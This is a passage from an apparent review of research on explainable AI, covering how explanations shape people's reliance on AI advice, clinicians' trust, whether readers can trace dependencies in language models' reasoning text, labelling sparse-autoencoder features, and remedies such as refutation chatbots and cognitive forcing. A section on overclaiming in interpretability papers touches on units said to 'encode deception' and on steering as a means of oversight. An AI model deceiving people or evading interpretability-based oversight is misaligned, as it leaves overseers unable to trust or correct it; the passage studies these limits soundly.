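Written explanations had the same double effect on lay people in the skin-cancer experiment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) attributes such results to people's tendency to believe long, plausible texts without checking their accuracy or logic.

In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI system more followed its recommendations more often and used its explanations more (r = 0.26), but used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are small and do not show whether trust reduced checking, since people who checked the evidence may have lost trust because of what they found. Still, they suggest that an explanation that increases trust could lead people to skip the evidence they need to catch a mistake.

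### Under-reliance and the newest averages

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then an explanation too. Their accuracy was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8% in the three stages, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was equally accurate on these questions, participants could have gained another 26 percentage points by copying its answers. They relied on it too little, and the explanations did not change that. The published test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

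The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result among specialists, in a study where 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heatmap did not produce a significant further gain. Accuracy was already high with the prediction, so a modest benefit from the heatmap would be hard to detect.

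A broader review appears more favourable. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) identified 140 studies, 53 of them on explanations or on showing the AI's uncertainty. They count 38 in which these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, and 22 in which some formats made the task more demanding or led people to rely on the AI too much. These counts total 60, so at least seven of the 53 studies must have found both benefits and drawbacks.

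Counting studies in this way does not show how large the effects were, and it gives a tiny study as much weight as a large trial. Strong and colleagues did not combine the results into one estimate because the tasks and measures differed too much. They also grouped explanations with confidence scores, although Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score alone worked about as well as one with an explanation. The review therefore does not contradict the experiments in which explanations added little to a prediction.

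### What clinicians say about trust

Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied on people's own reports. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), screened 778 articles and found ten suitable studies. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two reported that they could raise or lower it, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

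The evidence is weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies, and one study had only two physicians. The largest, with 295 physicians in Taiwan, found that those who considered the AI's results easier to explain were more willing to trust it. This is a correlation between opinions, so it does not show that adding an explanation would increase their trust.

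None of the ten studies tried to work out how much trust was appropriate, so an increase in trust could have been good or bad for patients. In one of them, 41 practitioners considered AI recommendations about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped explanations because they were long or seemed redundant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

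Clinicians can also trust a model for one task and not for another. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggested treatments based on patients' questionnaires. The psychologists first made sense of the model, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided whether to rely on it. They were willing to use it for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, if there were safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk. A single score for "trust in the AI" would not have captured these conditions.

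### When two methods explain one alert differently

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. At a bank, SHAP might attribute Alex's score mainly to the number of loans, while another method attributes it mainly to the payment rate. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond to such a conflict.

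The interviewees saw records of two hospital patients and alerts from a model that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind each alert. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, while the second method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

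The conflict did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient anyway and were used to different pieces of evidence leading to the same conclusion. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But one doctor said information out of context was enough to make them less certain, and several participants said ambiguous factors could cause confusion. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted the tool more when it agreed with their own thinking.

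This tolerance makes sense for an alert meant only to send someone to the bedside. It would be riskier if the explanation determined the treatment, since different causes may call for different drugs. One doctor trusted the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

Every alert in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians never had to decide whether conflicting explanations signaled a false alarm. They also looked at a prototype and described what they would do, but they may act differently on a busy ward. The researchers compared the explanations with the vital sign that triggered the alarm. The model may have used something else to predict the alarm hours in advance, in which case the explanation that seemed wrong could have been the faithful one.

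### Opposite effects behind an average

An average effect close to zero can hide opposite effects on different cases or different people. There is good evidence for opposite effects on cases: in several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses partly cancelled out. Studies that report only overall accuracy can't show this, and their results depend on how often the researchers let the AI be wrong.

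There is much less evidence that explanations help some people and harm others. The most direct evidence comes from the ten clinicians who read pregnancy scans, some of whom did better with explanations and some worse, perhaps partly by chance. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a larger study of 223 physicians who read chest X-rays with or without marks showing the relevant area. The marks made doctors in internal and emergency medicine significantly more accurate (p = 0.042) but did not significantly help radiologists (p = 0.12). These results do not show that the marks made anyone less accurate. They also do not establish that the two groups responded differently, because similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

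Vasconcelos and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with people who don't. They found no differences in the hardest mazes. In the medium mazes, the highlighted path seemed to reduce over-reliance more among people who enjoy such thinking less, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

In the beer-review task, highlights may have modestly raised some people's accuracy and lowered other people's, but the data don't show that they did. The standard deviation of people's accuracy was 5 percentage points without highlights and 6 with them. Highlights could have produced that increase by raising some people's accuracy by about 3 points and lowering other people's by the same amount, regardless of skill (√(6² − 5²) is 3.3). But the published figures are rounded, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

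Most experiments cannot settle the question because each participant works either with explanations or without them, so nobody knows how the same person would have done in the other group. Testing everyone both ways, in random order, would solve this problem but requires many cases. For someone who is right about 80% of the time, distinguishing a change of 5 percentage points from chance (by two standard errors) would take about 500 cases with explanations and 500 without, whereas the neurosurgeons read 25.

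## Reading the reasoning text and internal features of language models

People have to learn how to read an attribution chart or a heatmap, but they seem to need no such lesson for reasoning text, the step-by-step text that many language models write before they answer. Anyone who can follow a worked solution in a school maths book can follow it. Unlike the written explanations in the skin-cancer experiment, which a language model composed to support a prediction that already existed, reasoning text can affect the answer. The model produces it one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next one.

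Readers naturally treat a model's reasoning text as an argument in which earlier steps justify later ones, which is a sound way to check whether the solution is correct. But to use the text to explain the model, they need to know which earlier steps caused the model to write each later one, and these may not be the steps that justify it.

### Deleting a step to see what changes

In August 2025, three researchers tested whether people can identify which steps in a model's reasoning text influence later ones. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve grade-school maths problems, and split the reasoning text into sentences. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model generate the later one again. The model always chose the most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. A separate language model then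 rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. If the meaning had changed a lot, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

The researchers turned the results into a test of 50 questions, which 80 people took. Each question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence. Participants had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the model began the target sentence when the influential one was missing.

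In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, the model calculated Charleston's flock as 4 times 20. Most participants thought this sentence depended on an early sentence about Charleston having four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Deleting the early sentence changed little because the model had repeated the fact about Charleston just before the target. Without the sentence about Seattle, the model instead started to write about finding Charleston's number in order to get Toulouse's. A careful reader might have worked out the right answer.

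Other dependencies are much harder to guess. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, DeepSeek-R1 calculated a total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted them, the model went straight on to state the total cost. Nothing in the meaning of those words explains why they would lead to a second check 17 sentences later, and most participants instead traced the question to the step that calculated the discounted price of a glass.

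This example also shows a weakness in the method. Suppose the model gave the doubting sentence a 51% chance and the concluding one 49% (invented figures). Because the model always picks the likelier option, almost any small change to the text could change its choice. The deleted words would then count as influential even though they had changed the probabilities by only a few percentage points. Measuring the change in the probabilities would distinguish such cases from real dependencies.

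### A majority for the wrong step

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or maths averaged 28%, and the others 30%. Those who had seen reasoning text before averaged 29%, and the 12 who had not averaged 30%. Neither how often people used AI nor whether they held a master's degree made a significant difference. People who took longer over a question were no more accurate, nor were those who expected to do well. None of these measures identifies people who study reasoning models professionally, so the experiment does not show that specialists would fail too.

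Accuracy was 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on text from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B figure is below chance, which suggests that readers were choosing systematically rather than guessing. They probably chose the sentence that best justified the target, and in Qwen's text the model usually didn't need that sentence.

Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the correct answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen if 80 people guessed independently. That sentence was correct on only ten of the 25 questions (40%). Ten or more matches would occur about 7% of the time even if the correct answers were unrelated to people's choices. A reviewer who checked her reading with colleagues would often have found that they agreed with her, but on most of these questions their shared answer would have been wrong.

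The researchers used easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the links between steps. They expect similar results in other domains, but this is uncertain. A model may be able to solve a simple sum without most of the text it writes, in which case many of its sentences have little effect. If it cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, its later steps may depend more closely on the steps a reader would pick.

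### How an internal unit gets its label

Other researchers bypass the text and look inside the network, where they find only long lists of numbers. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few simpler parts:

list of numbers ≈ fixed offset + strength of unit 1 × direction 1 + strength of unit 2 × direction 2 + …

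The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of units, each with its own direction. Training rewards it for reproducing the original list and penalises it for using many units at once, so most units have a strength of zero for any given word. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one stands for a single concept. Unlike input features, such as Alex's number of loans, these features are internal to the network.

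A unit has no name, so a person or a language model has to write a feature label, a short description of what the unit responds to. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the usual procedure in *C2R* with a unit from the language model Gemma-2-2B. They collected 15 snippets of text in which the unit responded strongly and marked the words that triggered it. The marked words included "round", describing a bowl and a mosquito bite, and "circular", describing features on the Moon's surface. A language model given the snippets described the unit as responding to words for round or circular shapes.

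A language model tests the label by reading it and predicting which of 15 new snippets will activate the unit. One mentions the eleventh round of a sports series. Readers can disagree about this snippet because all 15 original snippets fit two theories of what activates the unit. A reader who takes the label literally will predict no response, since a round of a competition has no shape, while a reader who thinks the unit responds to the word "round" in any sense will predict a response.

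### What the strongest examples leave out

The most strongly activating examples can also suggest a label that is too broad. Suppose a unit in an image network responds only to dogs, and a collection of 10,000 images includes 1,000 of animals, 100 of which show dogs (invented figures). Reviewers who see the top images will accept "dog", but they have no reason to reject "animal", since every image shows one. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this kind of rating measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Both labels have perfect recall, but "animal" also fits 900 images that reviewers never see because they don't activate the unit. The correlation between the label and the unit's activity takes these images into account. If the unit is either on or off, the correlation is 1 for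 "dog" and about 0.30 for "animal".

A label can also be too simple because it leaves out the unit's exceptions. Jin and colleagues describe a unit that responds to words starting with S except "short" and "small", because more specific units respond to those words instead. The exceptions cannot appear in a list of the strongest examples, so a reader will not suspect them.

Sometimes the examples miss the pattern altogether. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a unit with 45 stored examples, most of which highlighted the English word "the". When they fed the model each of the roughly 256,000 entries in its vocabulary separately, 22 activated the unit, and none of these appeared in the stored examples. Many were forms of "in the" in other languages, such as the Italian "nella". No vocabulary entry activated another unit by itself, but 39 did when they followed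 the word "Despite", including "flawless" and "manageable". Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common the problem is.

Even a perfect account of what activates a unit may not reveal what the unit does. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that automatic labels are based only on the texts that activate a unit, not on how it influences the model's output. Liu and colleagues studied both what activates a unit and how it influences the output. To measure the influence, they artificially strengthened a unit and recorded which words became more likely. A unit that responded to text about tourism made the model more likely to write place names such as Malibu and Kauai. One that responded to "progress" made British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" more likely.

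The researchers had well-supported descriptions of both what a unit responded to and what it promoted for 215 units. Of these, 29.3% responded to and promoted the same concept, and 63.7% promoted a different but related one. The researchers could establish no connection for the remaining 7.0%. A language model helped classify the pairs and the researchers reviewed them, so the exact shares depend on how they distinguished "same" from "related".

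Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the label "tourism" without either misreading it. One wants to know when the unit is active and finds that the label predicts this well. The other wants to control what the model writes, but strengthening the unit produces a list of place names, so this reviewer concludes that the label is wrong.

### Asking a crowd about lizards

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted human judgments that would catch labels like "animal". They asked people whether a given image contained the concept a label named, rather than asking them to rate the label, and then calculated the correlation between the answers and the unit's activity. Getting three answers for every image in the collection would have cost about $600 per label. They cut the number of images about thirtyfold by favouring those that activated the unit strongly and that an inexpensive image model scored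 as likely to contain the concept, then corrected the calculation for this unequal sampling.

The remaining difficulty was careless or mistaken answers. In a trial with five units and unambiguous concepts such as lizards, nine people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each of 300 images. About 13% of individual answers were wrong. This error rate is a problem because most concepts are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images show a lizard, a rater with this error rate will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 13,000 others.

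A majority vote reduces such errors, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule instead:

odds of a lizard = odds before any answers × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes answers − no answers)

One version of the method starts from a 1% chance that an image shows a lizard. Three "yes" answers raise that chance to about 75%, while two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it only to about 6%. A majority vote would count both images as showing lizards. Weighing the answers this way cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

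The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. That may be reasonable for mistakes made by clicking too fast, but readers of the reasoning text often chose the same wrong sentence. If five people share a misconception about what counts as a lizard, the formula treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

The researchers used these methods to compare labels from several popular techniques on two vision models. Weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", did best overall, ahead of recent descriptions written by language models. Someone choosing the label that reads best would probably have picked a full sentence instead.

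### Three experts and 16,384 units

Crowds can recognise lizards, but units in language models often respond to subtler patterns. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three interpretability researchers check the labels of 16,384 units from the language model Gemma-2-9b. Three other language models had each written a label for every unit. The experts looked at texts that activated a unit, compared them with the labels, and put the unit in one of five categories:

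- The labels describe the unit well.
- The labels miss a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- The labels miss a pattern in the context, such as a topic.
- The unit responds to texts with nothing in common, so no label would fit.
- The unit and a similar one divide a concept between them arbitrarily.

Experts can easily miss the last category when they look at one unit at a time. One unit responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but a neighbouring unit responded to "state". The neighbour's label, which mentioned references to "state", was accurate. An expert could see the fault only by reading the examples for both units side by side.

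Each expert spent about two hours assigning final categories to between 85 and 106 units by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts was 0.48 to 0.66, much higher than for most ratings of explanations. These values are presumably based on the 33 units that more than one expert had categorised by hand, so they are imprecise. The experts differed mainly in strictness. One would accept a label as adequate when another saw no coherent pattern in the unit's examples.

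The three experts' overall totals looked more alike than their judgments of individual units. After the software extended their judgments, each expert had between 7,100 and 7,700 units with no coherent pattern. But the number of units whose labels missed a pattern in the form of the words was 70 for one expert and 1,187 for another. The software produced these two totals from only three and six judgments made by hand, so one different decision could have changed them greatly.

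To check the judgments, one of the study's authors categorised 233 units again, taking more time and using written reasons from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared everyone's judgments with this reference using macro-F1, a score that gives each category equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match. The experts' hand-made judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and those the software had extended from them scored 0.23 to 0.29. However, the reference is one informed person's opinion, and a language model helped to shape it.

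The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the units without a coherent pattern. A simple rule based on the labels' automatic scores recognised only 10% of them and rated 58% of them well described, so a team that relied on the scores would have trusted many labels for units that may not mean anything. The experts also accepted fewer of the units that the reference counted as well described, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the rule.

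One expert read a summary of the labels before looking at the examples, and this influenced the expert's judgments. For one unit, the summary was "missing", so the expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and judged the labels inadequate. The expert later looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other units. The other two experts formed a view from the examples first and had no such reversals. With only three people, this is weak evidence about the effect of reading order, but clinicians similarly judged a heatmap by what they already expected to see.

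### Do concrete questions bring agreement?

In the study of Manifestation Units, nine people rated answers about network units and barely agreed on the quality of the answers. Two studies from 2026 only partly support the idea that reviewers might agree more if they had to predict whether a unit will respond to a particular text.

Jin and colleagues gave three people the same job as the automatic procedure. Each person studied the examples for 30 units, wrote labels and predicted which of 15 new snippets would activate each unit. The language model GPT-5-mini made the same 450 predictions. On average, 97.3% of a person's predictions matched the model's, and the individual match rates imply that any two people agreed at least 94% of the time. Assuming a third of the snippets activated the units, a person and the model would match 56% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.94. A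 different proportion would change both figures.

These predictions were probably mostly right as well. Automatic predictions were correct about 92% of the time on a larger sample from the two kinds of autoencoder that supplied the units. With the reasoning text, by contrast, people agreed on wrong answers. But many of the snippets made the task easy. For example, someone who has read the label about round shapes would not expect the unit to respond to a list of Asian countries. The snippet about the eleventh round is a much harder test of the label, and a set of such snippets would probably have produced less agreement and more mistakes.

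People and the model agreed less closely about which labels were better. A label's score is the share of predictions that were correct, and the correlations between people's scores and the model's ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. These correlations are compatible with a match rate of 97.3% because most labels scored well and one different prediction out of 15 changes a score by almost seven percentage points.

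Liu and colleagues had two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently judge the same 40 units. The researchers assessed how plausible each explanation of what a unit does was, and whether the unit promotes the concept it responds to, a related one, or something unconnected. They agreed much more on the first question, which was more general.

| Question | Reviewers | Agreement |
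|---|---|---|
| Will the unit respond to this snippet? (Jin and colleagues) | 3 people, each compared with GPT-5-mini | 97.3% |
| Is the account of the unit plausible enough to pass? (Liu and colleagues) | 2 experts | 92.5%, kappa 0.83 |
| How are the unit's input and output related? (Liu and colleagues) | The same 2 experts | 70.0%, kappa 0.58 |
| What, if anything, is wrong with the labels? (Kim and colleagues) | 3 experts | kappa 0.48 to 0.66 |

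The choice of units helps explain the high agreement on plausibility. Liu and colleagues chose accounts with low, middling and high automatic scores, and reviewers can easily separate a bad account from a good one. The answers about Manifestation Units, by contrast, were probably similar in quality. The specific question was harder because the boundaries between its categories are unclear. Liu and colleagues say that a unit that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" stays with the same concept, but that a unit that responds to game mechanics and promotes "balance" moves to a related concept. A careful reviewer could defend either answer in both cases.

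Asking about a particular case therefore helps if reviewers can predict the answer and someone can check it. Asking reviewers to choose among named categories is less useful if they draw the boundaries differently. Even simple questions do not guarantee agreement. If two of the Mechanical Turk raters each made errors 13% of the time, independently of each other, they would have given the same answer about a lizard in only 77% of cases.

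### When a paper's wording goes beyond its method

Most readers learn about a unit from a paper that describes it, and the wording can suggest more than the experiment established. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such statements with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of causal question. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

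- **Association:** can an observer predict from the activity inside the model whether it will refuse?
- **Intervention:** does changing that activity make refusals more or less frequent?
- **Counterfactual:** would the model have refused this particular request, which it in fact answered, if the activity had been different?

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, if the label "deception" predicts which texts activate a unit, that is evidence that the unit is associated with deception. Saying that the unit "represents" deception usually suggests that the model also uses the unit when it deceives.

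Researchers can test such a suggestion by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a unit. Ronge and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic raised a unit labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its normal maximum. The model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering with the open model Llama 3.1 but found it fragile, because the effect depended on which layer of the network they changed, how strongly they changed it and the surrounding text. A successful demonstration with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same unit will do with another.

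Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to estimate how often the wording is stronger than the methods support. They rated each claim twice, once for the level its method could establish and once for the level its wording implied. "Correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "represents" as the highest level. "The circuit" also counted as the highest level, because the definite article suggests that no other part of the network could do the same job. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording above the level of the method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was two levels for 12.4% of the claims, as when researchers find that an outside program can read a concept from the network's activity and report that the model "encodes" it.

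The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not seem to be the reason. It was higher in papers that set out to find the circuit behind a behaviour (64% on average) than in papers on practical applications (35%).

The annotators were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the claims first, then it and six other models classified them separately using the same written rules. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, both below the conventional minimum of 0.667. The models hardly agreed in their reported confidence, with an alpha of 0.11. People wrote the definitions and reviewed the reasoning on a few example papers. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

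The result also depends on the rules for judging claims. Many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean only that a concept can be read from the network, and "the circuit" may refer to the one the paper just described. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims in which only such informal wording went beyond what the method supports, the rate fell to 47.0%. The rules also treated a hedged phrase such as "may encode" the same as "encodes", although the annotators noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. The researchers therefore say their figure measures how the wording could mislead readers, not whether the findings are wrong or what the papers' authors meant.

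Nobody asked human readers what they took these claims to mean, so the analysis does not show how many people would be misled. Readers from outside the field are probably most at risk. An interpretability researcher who reads that a unit "encodes deception" may take this to mean that its activity helps to predict deceptive text. A regulator may think that switching the unit off would stop the model from deceiving anyone, and approve a safety plan that relies on doing so.

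## Ways to narrow the gap

Someone could correct the regulator by explaining that predicting deceptive text from a unit's activity does not show what switching the unit off would do, and then pointing to an experiment that does. The most direct remedy for misread charts works the same way. Researchers have also tried to get people to read more carefully, organisations can change how they review explanations, and courts can decide what an intelligible explanation requires.

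### Correcting the misreading

In the interviews about Alex, some people still believed that steep ICE curves show importance after seeing a chart that does show importance. Xuan and colleagues explain this with research on misconceptions. A mistaken belief can survive alongside correct information until the person notices that the two conflict. One theory, the knowledge revision components framework, holds that people cannot erase what they have learned, but that they revise it best when they have the old belief and a plausible alternative in mind at the same time.

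Refutation texts state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. They can change people's minds more effectively than the correct account alone. Rich and colleagues found that people revised their misconceptions less successfully when a text only told them they were wrong, without explaining why.

The Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that Xuan and colleagues presented in September 2026, writes a short refutation whenever a reader needs one. For example, a reader looking at Alex's ICE curves might ask which feature mattered most.

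1. The chatbot identifies what the reader wants to know, which is the importance of the features.
2. It checks whether ICE curves can answer that question.
3. Since they cannot, it explains that each curve comes from varying one feature while the rest stay fixed. The curve therefore shows how the score would respond to a change, but not how much the feature contributed to the present score.
4. It shows an attribution chart and explains why this chart can answer the question.

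When the explanation on the screen is enough, the chatbot answers from it. A language model interprets the question, but it does not have to work out what each chart can show, because the researchers wrote an entry for every format with its purpose, how software generates it and which conclusions it cannot support. The chatbot mentions only the limit that matters for the question, because lay readers would struggle to find it in a full list.

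### Testing the Navigator on 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online, mostly on people who knew little about AI. Each participant worked with either attributions or ICE curves. One group saw the explanation and a short note about what it conveys. A second group could also question a reduced version of the Navigator that performed only the first three steps. This version told them why a chart could not answer a question, but not where to find the answer. A third group had the full Navigator.

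Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers then took the chatbot away, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Six of the ten were outside the explanation's scope, so the right answer to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | Explanation and note | Reduced chatbot | Full Navigator |
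|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope of attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Outside the scope of ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Within the scope of attributions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All the differences within a row are statistically significant except the one between the two chatbots in the last row. For questions within the scope of ICE curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation and note. These gains rule out a simple explanation of the results. If people had merely learned that "cannot tell" was a safe answer, they would have done worse on questions that the chart could answer. (The paper's overall accuracies do not all follow from the separate figures. For attributions without a chatbot, four questions within scope and six outside it would give 44.3%, but the paper reports 49.3%.)

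Practice may account for part of the improvement over the first group, because people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for those without one, and asked 11 or 12 questions on average. The full Navigator probably did better than the reduced one because of the complementary explanation. Extra time cannot explain that difference, since the two versions took about equally long.

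No group received complementary explanations without the refutation. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because such explanations had not reliably corrected people in the interviews. But nine interviews cannot show how well people would have done on this test. The experiment shows that adding complementary explanations to a refutation helps, but not how much they would help on their own.

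The test also suited the Navigator, because it asked about the kinds of misreading that had come up in the interviews, and the Navigator's entries covered those misreadings. The Navigator may do less well with mistakes that nobody foresaw. Participants took the test in the same session, so the results do not show how long the improvement lasts. Even with the full Navigator, they missed about a third of the out-of-scope questions about attributions and two-fifths of those about ICE curves.

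The reduced chatbot told people about the attribution chart's limits without giving them an answer, and they rated the chart as less detailed than people with no chatbot did, although both groups saw the same chart. The full Navigator removed this effect, and people found it more useful than the reduced version. A bank that wanted to use it would need someone who understands each method well enough to write its entry. It should also expect many out-of-scope questions. A language model that sorted the participants' questions classed 77.5% of them as out of scope.

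### Deciding before seeing the advice

A loan officer can know what a chart means and still accept the network's recommendation without looking at the chart. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision, for instance with a checklist or a pause. Their 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour.

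A simulated AI system recommended ingredient replacements and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, it recommended replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either decided first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or saw it only if they asked. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

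| Meals | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People probably rejected some good advice too. On these rough figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five.

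The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports forcing in general but does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though these two differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by popularity could therefore pick one that makes the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

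Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys demanding thinking, to see who benefited from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing made people high in this trait 21 percentage points more likely to choose the right ingredient to remove, and people low in it 17 points more likely. A fully correct answer also required the best replacement. The high group's rate of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the low group's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. Forcing apparently helped both groups notice the mistake, but mainly helped the high group correct it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* offers a likely reason, citing consistent evidence that people high in need for cognition seek out more information and process it more deeply.

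Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of partial explanations, which leave the reader to work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks a full explanation probably makes it fairly easy to check for mistakes, as the highlighted paths did in the mazes, so holding part of it back may only make checking harder. *An Experimental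 Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can overload people and reduce their performance or their trust.

There is less evidence on training. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, cites research on advice between people, where training through observation reduced cognitive biases and led people to take more advice. Taking more advice helps people who ignore good advice but could harm those who already follow bad advice. General technical education also seems unreliable as a remedy, since students on an AI course were impressed by unlabelled numbers and working data scientists misread their own tools. There is better evidence for the kind of practice the Navigator provides, which covers the typical misreadings of one format.

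### Explanations in steps and in dialogue

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, point out that prompting people to think about an explanation does not ensure that they understand it or make it less demanding. They propose giving explanations in steps, as physics teachers introduce Newton's mechanics before relativity. Their software first shows a few fixed factors that explain typical cases, then shows only what changes for unusual ones. For example, each bathroom might add $17,000 to a house's predicted price, and another $51,000 if the house is large. The reader has to remember one correction instead of a second full set of factors, but the explanation is an approximation and is less faithful than a separate one for each house.

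Another approach is to let readers choose what to ask. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 lay people and analysed results from 107. The participants learned about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group received all the explanations at once in a report. The other chose questions from a list, such as what would happen if one feature changed, and read the answers in a chat window.

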